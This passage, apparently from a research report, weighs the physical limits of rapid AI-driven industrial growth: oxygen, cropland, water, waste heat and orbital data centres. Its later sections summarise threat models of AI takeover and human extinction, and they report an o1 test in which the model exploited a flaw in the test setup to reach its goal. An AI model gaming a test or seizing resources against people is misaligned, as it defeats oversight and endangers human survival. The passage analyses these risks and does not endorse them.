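That figure assumes that energy use stays constant. If it grew by 3% a year, the oxygen would last only about 225 years, and if it doubled every year, about 14. But the fuel would run out first, because burning all the coal, oil, undersea methane and living matter in Freitas's estimates would use between 8% and 15% of the oxygen. With a 15% loss, air at sea level would hold about as much oxygen as air at 1,400 metres does now, and hundreds of millions of people already live higher than that.

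The carbon dioxide from burning coal would do far more damage than the loss of oxygen. Using up 1% of the atmosphere's oxygen this way would release over four times as much carbon as the air now contains.

Killing all the plants would not quickly remove the oxygen from the air. Freitas calculates that burning every living thing would use about 0.5% of it, and organic matter in soils could use up a similar amount as it decayed. Chemical reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would take millions of years to consume the rest. If machines replaced the plants, people would starve long before they suffocated.

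Machines could remove oxygen deliberately, perhaps to prevent rust, but they would have to find something to combine it with and somewhere to put the resulting compounds. Ordinary industrial growth would not remove oxygen by accident, and electric smelting of metal ores can release it. Of the three losses in Critch's scenarios, oxygen is the hardest to explain as a by-product of industry.

### Land for solar panels

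A hectare of solar panels in the American Midwest produces about 103 kilowatts on average. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cropland at about 1.6 billion hectares. Panels covering an equal area would produce about 165 terawatts, eight times today's energy use. If solar power supplied all the world's energy, the panels would need that much land after 71 years of 3% annual growth in energy use, or after three years of yearly doubling.

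Solar panels could go in deserts, which cover more area than cropland and get more sun. Machines need no rain or soil, so industry could fill the Sahara before it used farmland in places like Iowa. Floating panels could cover parts of the sea. If panels produced twice as much electricity per hectare, an economy that doubled every year would gain only one more year before it needed the same area.

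People would go hungry well before solar panels covered all farmland. Losing even a tenth of the world's cropland could raise food prices sharply, although people could make up for much of the loss by eating less meat. Korinek's human reservation would matter most at this stage, because a law protecting farmland could push the panels into deserts while there was still room there.

### Water from the sea

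Modern desalination plants push seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt, using about 3 kilowatt-hours for each cubic metre of fresh water. According to the FAO, farms, factories and households take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year. Desalinating that much would need an average of about 1.4 terawatts, or 7% of today's energy use.

Evaporating 1.5 litres of water removes about a kilowatt-hour of heat, and producing that much fresh water from seawater takes less than half a percent of that energy. A data centre on the coast could therefore make its own cooling water with a tiny fraction of its electricity. River water usually takes less energy to treat, so a data centre's owner might still prefer it.

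People could also afford desalinated water for drinking and washing, but not for growing basic crops. A kilogram of grain takes about a cubic metre of water to grow. A cubic metre of desalinated water costs at least 40 cents, while a kilogram of maize sells for about 17 cents. Farmers who lost their rivers and rain could not stay in business by desalinating seawater unless food became much more expensive or energy much cheaper.

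Because desalination is cheap, machines would also have little reason to fight over rivers. A legal limit on how much fresh water they could take would cost a wealthy machine economy very little, at least near the sea. Pumping water to high inland sites would cost more.

### Which harm would come first

The order depends on the energy source and the speed of growth. The carbon dioxide row in the table assumes that fossil fuels keep their present share of energy and that half the carbon dioxide stays in the air. The cropland row assumes that solar panels supply all energy, and the waste heat calculation assumes that the heat comes from sources such as fusion.

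| Effect | If energy use grows 3% a year | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air reaches twice today's level | 62 years | 7 years |
| Solar panels need an area equal to all cropland | 71 years | 3 years |
| Waste heat reaches 1 watt per square metre | 110 years | 5 years |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 212 years | 9 years |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 12 °C | 236 years | 10 years |
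| Oxygen falls by half | The fuel runs out first | The fuel runs out first |

At 3% growth, carbon dioxide is a much more urgent problem than waste heat. With yearly doubling, both become problems at nearly the same time, because carbon dioxide builds up over years while waste heat depends on how much energy machines are using at a given time. An economy without fossil fuels would still face the limits on land and heat.

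The table omits fresh water because shortages are local. Water could be the first limit reached in a dry inland region, as it already is in some towns with data centres, but such shortages would not make the whole planet unlivable.

If machine industry grew by 3% a year, more than a century would pass between the first watt per square metre and 12 °C of warming. If it doubled every year, people would have less than six years to recognise the danger, agree on a limit and enforce it.

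### The case for yearly doubling

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow by putting its output into more machines and factories. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

Output could double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would be little use without people to work in them. If robots could do that work and build more robots, a lack of workers would no longer limit growth. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

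Binder expects a delay between the arrival of AGI and such growth, because the economy would first need robots and the tools to make them. He estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If all energy use followed this path and then doubled every one to two years, waste heat would reach 1 watt per square metre about 9 to 11 years after AGI arrived and would be enough to warm the Earth by 6 °C after about 13 to 20 years.

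In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for even faster growth, with the economy doubling every week. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without them, and finally factories build things atom by atom. With weekly doubling, energy use could rise from today's level to 510 TW in about five weeks, so limits on land and heat would soon slow growth on Earth regardless of what people decided.

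### The case for slower growth

Robot production is growing much more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot, although rates vary widely. The current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current level. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise. Binder expects production of tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of AGI. If humanoid production doubled every three years, it would take about 30 years to reach 20 million a year, but investment after AGI could be much greater than it is now.

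Binder argues that raw materials would not stop the growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become far more expensive without slowing the economy much. Cheap oil would run out, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it, and output would then double closer to every two years than every one. This argument is persuasive for the first few doublings but weaker for an economy 500 times larger, because the tables describe today's mines and Binder's estimate leaves out the rising cost of poorer ores. He expects new technology to have transformed production by then.

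Limited human demand might slow growth sooner. By Binder's estimate, giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, waste heat would be only about 0.4 watts per square metre. People might then want mansions and constant personal care, but ordinary consumption would be unlikely to raise energy use to 520 times today's level. Growth on that scale would probably require machines that expanded for their own purposes, or governments and companies that kept building to stay ahead of rivals. Binder thinks such competition would keep investment high.

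*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that information technology cannot free an economy from limits to growth because processing information also uses energy. Nachtrieb and Smith list other factors that could slow AI's growth, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training. The growth rates in their model don't account for these factors and stay constant until energy runs short.

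### What is possible and what is likely

Waste heat limits follow from well-tested physics, but the dates when growth would reach them depend on an assumed growth rate. Binder's calculation is also conditional, showing what an economy could do after AGI had learned to do physical work, if its owners reinvested nearly everything. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is.

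Turning the possibility into a forecast would require estimates of when AGI will arrive, how soon robots can replace workers throughout industry, and whether governments will restrict the robots. Binder leaves the date of AGI open and mentions both 2030 and 2050. He is more confident that regulation would fail to stop the growth, because any country that allowed it would become much richer and more powerful than its neighbours. But a country that can outproduce all others might also be able to enforce a limit on them, and every government would have a reason to agree to a limit while its leaders still needed a tolerable climate.

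AI systems that had taken control might keep the Earth livable if doing so required little sacrifice. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* considered climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than machines blocking out the Sun. The commenter guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the machines by "more like a month than a year". That could be right only if the machines could soon continue their growth in space. A machine economy confined to the Earth would have to stop increasing its energy use to keep the planet livable, and it would sacrifice more with every doubling it gave up.

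## Engineering studies and tests of computing in space

Low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground, is the nearest place where machines could collect energy and release heat away from the Earth. The only AI computers there so far are small and experimental, but several companies plan to run data centres there.

### Why orbit suits machines

Orbit lacks breathable air and drinking water, which computers don't need, but it has plenty of sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night around the planet, so it is in sunlight almost all the time. According to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, a solar panel in such an orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at middle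 latitudes.

Satellites also have no neighbours to object to noise or exhaust. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power for a* (2026) reports that in some places a new AI data centre can wait five to 15 years for power, so orbital computing companies argue that launching servers could be quicker.

### Power

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that turn 22% of it into electricity produce about 300 watts per square metre, so a 1 GW data centre would need about 3.3 square kilometres of panels. On Midwestern farmland, panels with the same average output would cover about 97 square kilometres.

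Other orbits pass through the Earth's shadow, where satellites have to run on batteries. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how computing affected the battery of BUPT-1, a small Chinese research satellite about 490 km up. In normal use, the battery was about 16% discharged on average. Several days of continuous computing raised this to 35%, beyond the design limit of 30%. Even an increase from 25% to 30% would shorten the battery's life by about a quarter.

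### Getting rid of heat

Space is a poor place to cool a computer because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. For a flat radiator that radiates from both sides:

Heat shed per square metre = 2 × e × 5.67 × 10^−8 × T^4

T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins, and e measures how well its surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. With e = 0.9 and a temperature of 60 °C (333 kelvins), each square metre radiates about 1.25 kilowatts, so radiating 1 GW takes at least 0.8 square kilometres. The radiator would have to be larger than this because it also absorbs some sunlight and heat from the Earth. If one side faced the Earth, the Earth's infrared radiation alone would raise the required area to about 0.93 square kilometres.

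A hotter radiator can be much smaller. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) cites Elon Musk's claim that AI processors are designed to run at 370 kelvins (97 °C). A radiator at that temperature would need only about 0.5 square kilometres per gigawatt. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it, so they would have to run close to or above their usual cut-off of about 100 °C. A radiator at 60 °C is more realistic, because coolant leaves the chips in Nvidia's newest ground systems at close to that temperature.

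Even at 60 °C, the radiators would need only about a quarter of the solar panels' area, so their size does not rule out orbital computing. Engineers also have to move heat from a few hot chips to the radiators without adding too much weight. *Space-CIM* (2026) treats heat as the main constraint and proposes chips that calculate inside their memory.

The satellite BUPT-1 couldn't shed heat fast enough to keep its AI processors running at full load. One processor could run at full load for about nine hours before the surface it shared with other equipment reached the 30 °C limit. With two running, the surface reached the limit in about 40 minutes, and the satellite had shut both down within two hours. In another test, running a small model that interprets images heated the processor from 45 °C to the 55 °C cut-off in 48 seconds. These were ordinary commercial boards on a small satellite, so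 a spacecraft with large radiators should do much better.

### Radiation

Fast particles in orbit gradually damage chips and can flip bits of data. Radiation-hardened chips exist, but van Berkel notes that they are slower, more expensive and several generations behind.

Google researchers tested the Trillium TPU, an AI processor not hardened against radiation, in a proton beam in California. They estimated that a chip behind about 10 mm of aluminium would absorb 1.5 gray a year in orbit, or 7.5 gray over a five-year mission. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at 20 gray, but other tests still ran correctly at 150 gray, the highest dose tried.

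Errors in the data are harder to avoid than permanent damage. The tests found about one undetected, or "silent", error for every 0.17 gray of radiation. In orbit, that would mean about nine a year for each chip. If a chip answered one request a second, about one answer in three million would be affected, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider probably acceptable. But training a model on 10,000 chips would produce about ten silent errors an hour, and they leave open how much harm this would do.

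Li and colleagues ran boards without radiation hardening for several months and saw no radiation errors. This is encouraging, but the boards were far smaller and simpler than a data-centre processor.

### Links between satellites

Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors, which have to combine their results after every step. Satellites would use laser beams to connect the processors instead of the densely packed cables used on the ground.

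Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a 1-gigawatt data centre with 8,000 satellites of about 100 kilowatts each. The data centre's network can carry 28,800 terabytes a second between its two halves. The satellites, using the 100-gigabit lasers of today's Starlink network, could carry about 2 terabytes a second if they flew in a flat grid, or 10 in a cube. He estimates very roughly that the lower bandwidth would make training more than 100 times as expensive.

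Google's design uses much faster links. Its example cluster has 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one, with neighbours 100–200 metres apart. Laser beams spread out with distance, so satellites that fly close together receive a stronger signal and can handle more data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that each link could carry about 10 terabits a second, 100 times van Berkel's figure. In a laboratory test with off-the-shelf parts, they reached 0.8 terabits a second in each direction.

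By van Berkel's figures, training over 10-terabit links would be about four times slower than on the ground if the satellites were arranged in a cube, and 18 times slower if they were arranged in a flat grid, before accounting for longer delays. He thinks it is optimistic to expect affordable training of leading models in space within ten years.

Answering users' requests is much easier, because one satellite could hold an entire model and would rarely need the others. Van Berkel considers this use promising. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes building the solar cells, chips and radiator into the same panels and linking neighbouring units with half a metre of copper cable.

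### Repair

Technicians on the ground replace failed processors, which is impractical in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the simplest alternative is to launch spares with each satellite. Microsoft's sealed undersea tube of servers worked this way and had a low failure rate, but those servers did not have to survive a rocket launch or years of radiation.

Software can make up for some interruptions. Li and colleagues wrote a program that saves an AI model's progress whenever the satellite cuts power to cool down. With it, the satellite completed most of its requests, while an ordinary program that had to start over after each interruption completed none.

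*Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, an application from the American start-up Starcloud, gives the company's satellites an expected life of five years. AI servers on the ground last about as long, so their owners have to keep buying chips either way. But a building or power line on the ground can serve several generations of servers, whereas a satellite's solar panels and radiators burn up with its chips. With a five-year life, keeping a million satellites in service would mean replacing about 550 every day.

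### Launch price and the cost estimates

Launching a kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about $3,600. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that, at this price, launching a Starlink-type satellite costs $14,700 a year for each kilowatt of solar power it provides. At $200 a kilogram, the cost would fall to $810, which is within the range of $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centres pay for each kilowatt of electricity.

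Google's researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Reaching $200 at that rate would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, its much larger new rocket, or 180 a year. The researchers consider such growth unlikely unless other companies also launch large satellite constellations. Customers would therefore have to buy many launches before the price fell to the level they need.

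| Estimate | Launch price assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Not stated | Space becomes the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | $200 per kg by about 2035 | Launch costs about as much as electricity on the ground |
| van Berkel | $200 per kg | Launching 1 GW costs $2 billion; answering requests looks promising, but training costs over 100 times more |
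| Space Insider | Falcon 9 | Launch costs about $74,000 per processor |
| Space Insider | SpaceX's long-term target for Starship | Launch costs about $1,600 per processor |

The last two rows, from Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, show how much the case for computing in space depends on the launch price. Van Berkel accepts Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt. Launching them would cost $2 billion at $200 a kilogram but $36 billion at today's price, about as much as building a whole data centre on the ground. Supporters could still have a case if the satellites weighed twice as much, but not if the launch price stayed near its present level.

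Google's comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, so cheap launch alone might not be enough to make computing in space competitive. By van Berkel's figures, moving 1 GW into orbit would save roughly $27–41 billion on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, plus $0.6 billion a year on electricity. If the ground equipment would have lasted 15 years, three generations of satellites would be needed to replace it. After launch costs, the savings would leave about $10–15 billion for each generation, excluding its chips.

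SpaceX is less certain in its legal documents than Musk is in public. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes a warning in SpaceX's prospectus that its orbital plans "may not achieve commercial viability". American law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX's managers privately doubt the plan.

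### What has flown and what companies have only announced

| Project | In orbit by early December 2026 | Filed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud (United States) | One 60 kg satellite with a data-centre processor | 88,000 satellites |
| SpaceX's Starmind | None | Up to a million satellites, the first in late 2027 |
| Google's Suncatcher | None | A launch order with Blue Origin |
| Chinese projects | BUPT-1, BUPT-2 and the first 12 of 2,800 planned computing satellites | An industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030 |
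| ASCEND (Europe) | None | A goal of 1 GW before 2050 |

Starcloud has flown the most powerful processor, an Nvidia H100, which is widely used in data centres. SatNOGS's *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in a public satellite database, gives the satellite's launch date as 2 November 2025 and lists it as operational. Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and became the first spacecraft to train a language model. Feedbagel's *Nvidia-backed Starcloud Trains First AI Model in Space* identifies the Google model as the openly available Gemma. The model trained on the satellite, nanoGPT, is tiny by current standards. The flight showed that a data-centre chip can work in orbit, but a flight with one chip could not test the links or cooling that a large data centre would need.

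Starcloud's next satellite is a better test of cooling. Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite* describes a design with several processors and the largest folding radiator yet on a private satellite, with launch planned for October 2026. A third design would supply 200 kilowatts and weigh three tonnes. ISS Tracker's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* describes the company's longer-term plan. Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026. However, Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects the company to struggle to book launches once Falcon 9 retires in 2028.

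On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC, the American communications regulator, to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up, and SpaceX asked to be exempted from the usual launch deadlines. In its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX based its case on abundant solar energy and cooling by radiation.

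The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026 but set deadlines. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that SpaceX must begin by November 2033 and launch 10% of the satellites by 2035 and half by November 2038. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that the approval restricts which radio frequencies the satellites may use. SpaceX now has about 11,000 satellites in orbit, so meeting even the 2035 deadline would require a constellation about nine times as large.

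The computer for these satellites is still being designed. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced it on 1 December 2026. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that it fits 72 AI processors into a third of their usual space. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* puts the first launch in late 2027. This is slightly earlier than the date in SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, which says "as early as 2028".

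Google has tested its chips and lasers only on the ground. Jewett (2026) reported in November, in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, that Google had ordered a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. The order is a firmer commitment than a research paper, but it is still not a test in orbit.

ASCEND, a feasibility study funded by the European Commission and led by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, found in 2024 that orbital data centres were technically feasible. But it concluded that they would cut carbon emissions substantially only if Europe developed a rocket with a tenth of the life-cycle emissions of existing ones.

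### Harm from mines, factories and rockets

Orbital data centres would still need chip factories and mines on Earth. A million satellites with 72 processors each would carry 72 million processors, and replacing the satellites every five years would take more than 14 million new processors a year. In its prospectus, SpaceX sets a long-term goal of making a terawatt of computing hardware each year, about 18 times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Recyclers can recover gold and copper from old servers on the ground, but not from satellites that have burned up.

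The carbon dioxide from launches would be small compared with a gas-powered data centre's emissions. A Starship flight burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which produces about 2,750 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Van Berkel estimates that 50 flights could launch 1 GW of computing. Those flights would release about 140,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what a 1 GW gas power station emits in two weeks. This total excludes emissions from manufacturing the rockets, fuel and satellites. Replacing a data centre that used clean electricity would also save much less carbon.

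Soot from rockets may do more harm than their carbon dioxide. Rockets release soot in the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, so it can absorb sunlight for years. Methane engines should make less soot than the kerosene engines of Falcon 9, but how much less is uncertain.

### Metal in the upper atmosphere

Operators dispose of old satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere, which turns their aluminium into fine particles of alumina. Van Berkel describes a simulation by American government scientists in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year. The particles gathered between 10 and 30 km up, mostly away from the tropics, and changed temperatures higher in the atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C.

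In the simulation, these changes weakened the springtime ozone hole, so less ozone disappeared. But alumina particles can also speed up the chlorine reactions that destroy ozone, so the net effect on the ozone layer is uncertain. The amount of material falling back to Earth could also be far larger than anyone has simulated. Musk's goal of launching a million tonnes a year would eventually bring down about a million tonnes a year, 100 times as much as in the simulation.

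### Debris and the night sky

If 1% of a million satellites failed and could no longer steer, 10,000 would be dead, nearly as many as in SpaceX's current fleet. Air resistance brings down debris from 500 km within several years, but debris above 1,000 km can stay in orbit for centuries, and each collision creates more.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Scientific American that AI satellites appear to be larger than today's Starlink satellites, which makes them bigger targets. He said their complex cooling systems also add more ways to fail. He noted that SpaceX has lowered some of its Starlink satellites to reduce the risk of collisions while seeking permission to launch vastly more.

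Large constellations also interfere with astronomy. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision because so many bright satellites would undermine the study of the night sky. Van Berkel adds that each satellite would emit about 100 kilowatts of infrared radiation, a serious problem for infrared telescopes, and that radio telescopes already pick up unintended signals from Starlink.

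Most people who would lose a dark sky had no say in the FCC's decision. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the United States to have due regard for other countries' interests, but Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that its drafters did not have constellations of this size in mind. He wants countries to make such decisions together through the United Nations and perhaps write new rules.

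## Whether computing in space would leave the Earth to people

If orbital computing became cheap, AI infrastructure could in principle keep growing without taking anyone's farmland, water or clean air. People need breathable air and mild temperatures, which only the Earth provides, but machines mainly need energy and raw materials, nearly all of which lie beyond the Earth. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so machines that collected a millionth of it in space would receive about 2,200 times as much solar energy as the whole Earth does.

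### From space colonies to data centres

In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed moving heavy industry into space, where it could run on constant sunlight without polluting the air. He expected people to move too, into huge rotating cylinders. Jeff Bezos, who studied at Princeton and founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, took up the idea. He argued that heavy industry should leave the planet and that the Earth should be "rezoned" for homes and light industry, according to Fortune (2016).

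With capable AI, industry could move into space without human colonists. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Tipler (2015) saw no reason for violence between people confined to "a thin spherical shell of oxygen" and machines with a whole universe to expand into. He predicted that AI systems would leave the Earth and never look back, as most people's ancestors left East Africa's Rift Valley. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber also expected AI to expand into space, because most resources are there.

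Business leaders now make a commercial case for computing in space. Bezos predicted gigawatt data centres in space within 10 to 20 years, according to Reuters' *Data centres in space?* (2025). Musk said that "the only place you can really scale is space", according to Fortune (2026). Both men own rocket companies that would profit from the launches. Their forecasts concern cost and growth, and neither implies that machines would stop using the Earth.

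The online essay *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* makes that further claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It predicts that such systems would come to want things people have no use for and would move to places such as orbit and the asteroids. People would keep trading food, care and crafts with one another, and eventually it would seem as if superintelligence had never been developed. This would meet Korinek's condition that machines have no use for the fixed inputs that go into goods for people. The essay also argues that fighting over the Earth would take more of the machines' resources than finding the same materials elsewhere, since the planet holds only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass.

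### Why machines would use the Earth first

Every factory that could build a space industry is on the Earth. The economist Hanson (2020), in *We Colonize The Sun First*, points out that businesses gain a lot from being close together and spend only a few percent of income on energy, cooling and raw materials. As long as this is true and keeping people alive in space is expensive, he expects nearly all economic activity to stay on the Earth.

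Tipler's comparison with the Rift Valley also weakens his argument. People spread across the world from East Africa, but many millions still live there. Machines could likewise expand into space and remain on Earth.

The Earth would be worth more to the machines early on than its tiny share of the Sun's energy suggests, because it would supply almost everything they had. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 13 years, and the Sun's whole output 31 years after that. Waste heat would make most inhabited places too hot for people after about ten years. To prevent this, the machines would have to move most of their growth into space by then, long before the Earth became a negligible part of their economy.

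In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence could start faster by using the energy in living things as well as mining asteroids. The head start would be small, because living matter holds only about ten days' worth of sunlight, according to figures in his paper with Benson-Tilsen. His more troubling reason is that people left on the Earth might build a rival superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it.

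Distance does not remove that danger. Replying to readers, the separation essay's writer accepted that a superintelligence might interfere with people who tried to build another, and suggested that the two sides agree on limits in advance. The writer also conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that people would do better not to build superintelligence at all.

### Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire

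In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that the solar system's size would not protect people. He imagines superintelligent machines surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy they collect by about one part in 2.2 billion.

The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. Similarly, machines that cared about people could keep them alive even in a small solar system, but machines that did not care would gain slightly by taking the Earth's sunlight too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved a similar result for their indifferent agent.

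Trade might not secure the sunlight for people, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that the machines would gain more by trading with people than by taking their land. Suppose people could use the sunlight to make goods worth $10 to the machines, and the machines could use it to make goods worth $77. The machines would then gain at most $10 from trade and $77 from taking the sunlight. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still end up in glue factories after cars arrived because their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

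His argument also requires at least one superintelligence to want all the energy it can get. He expects this because AI companies profit from systems that work persistently and would replace one that settled for a single solar panel. His evidence includes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model exploited a flaw in the test setup, started the program itself and got the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that an AI system would keep seeking energy without limit.

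### What solar collectors could do to the Earth's sunlight

The satellites companies now plan would barely dim the Earth. If each of SpaceX's million satellites carried enough panels to produce 100 kilowatts, the panels would cover about 330 square kilometres in total. Even if they all passed in front of the Sun at once, they would block less than three-millionths of the Earth's sunlight.

Blocking 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take about 1.3 million square kilometres of panels between the Earth and the Sun. They would produce about 380 terawatts, 19 times the world's current energy use. The Earth would cool by about 0.7 °C according to Balbi and Lingam's formula, though the actual cooling would probably be greater.

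Collectors around the Sun could do far more damage. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that self-copying machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the material to surround the Sun with collectors. Most of the construction would happen in the last few years, so people on Earth might notice little dimming before then.

A complete shell of machines around the Sun at Mercury's distance would block all direct sunlight, but the energy it captured would eventually leave as heat. If the heat left evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared radiation. Crops cannot grow on infrared, so people would lose their food even if the planet stayed warm. If the machines directed their waste heat away from the Earth, the planet would also freeze.

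Letting sunlight reach the Earth could mean giving up more of the Sun's light than Yudkowsky's $77 suggests. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so light from its whole face converges on the Earth in a broad cone. At Mercury's distance, the cone is about 860,000 km across. To keep the cone clear, about 14 in every million collectors there would have to turn edge-on at any given time. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $2.3 million. More collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through the gap and missed the Earth, bringing the loss back towards the equivalent of $77.

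Even with nothing blocking sunlight from the Earth, people would lose it if machines eventually dismantled the Sun. *On eating the sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years and treats that mass as material for computers.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Machines might spare the Earth even if they cared about people only slightly, because they would give up very little by doing so. Paul Christiano argued this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he said the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people was closer to 50% than 99%.

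Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a patient AI would lose almost nothing from the delay.

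Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. The motive might come from its training, or from expecting a reward from others who cared about people, such as aliens it met later. If an AI took over, he still estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die, partly because the takeover itself could be violent. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

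Slight concern for people might not be enough if several AI systems were competing. If their economies doubled every year, a system that paused for a month would have an economy about 6% smaller than its rivals'. If they doubled every week, its economy would be about a twentieth the size of theirs. The pause would forgo only a small share of everything the machines could ever reach, but it could determine which of them survived to reach it. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might refuse to wait, and that even a capable one might never act on so low a priority.

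An AI could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that running human bodies takes only about one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's energy output, although growing their food takes far more. Greenblatt says an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. He thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than this, but probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have.

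Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 5* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Soares argues that giving an AI a slight concern of the right kind is almost as hard as aligning it fully. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt put it at 85%. This disagreement is about what training leads an AI to care about, so the Earth's share of sunlight cannot settle it.

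Human behaviour gives mixed evidence about whether machines would leave the Earth to people. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that people are asking machines to let them keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Another reader replied that people have driven many species extinct and usually create nature reserves on land of little economic value. If machines did the same, they might protect a remote island but build on farmland.

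Even if slight concern did keep people alive, it might leave them powerless. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely outcome in which people live well on a tiny share of the available resources but permanently lose control of the future.

### Trade, property and the cost of a fight

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for people might leave them enough to live on. Suppose it can either take everything people produce now, leaving them little reason to produce more, or tax them every year. Let S be what it gains in the first year by taking everything, s what it gains in each later year after doing so, and T the yearly tax. The AI prefers to tax if:

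d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

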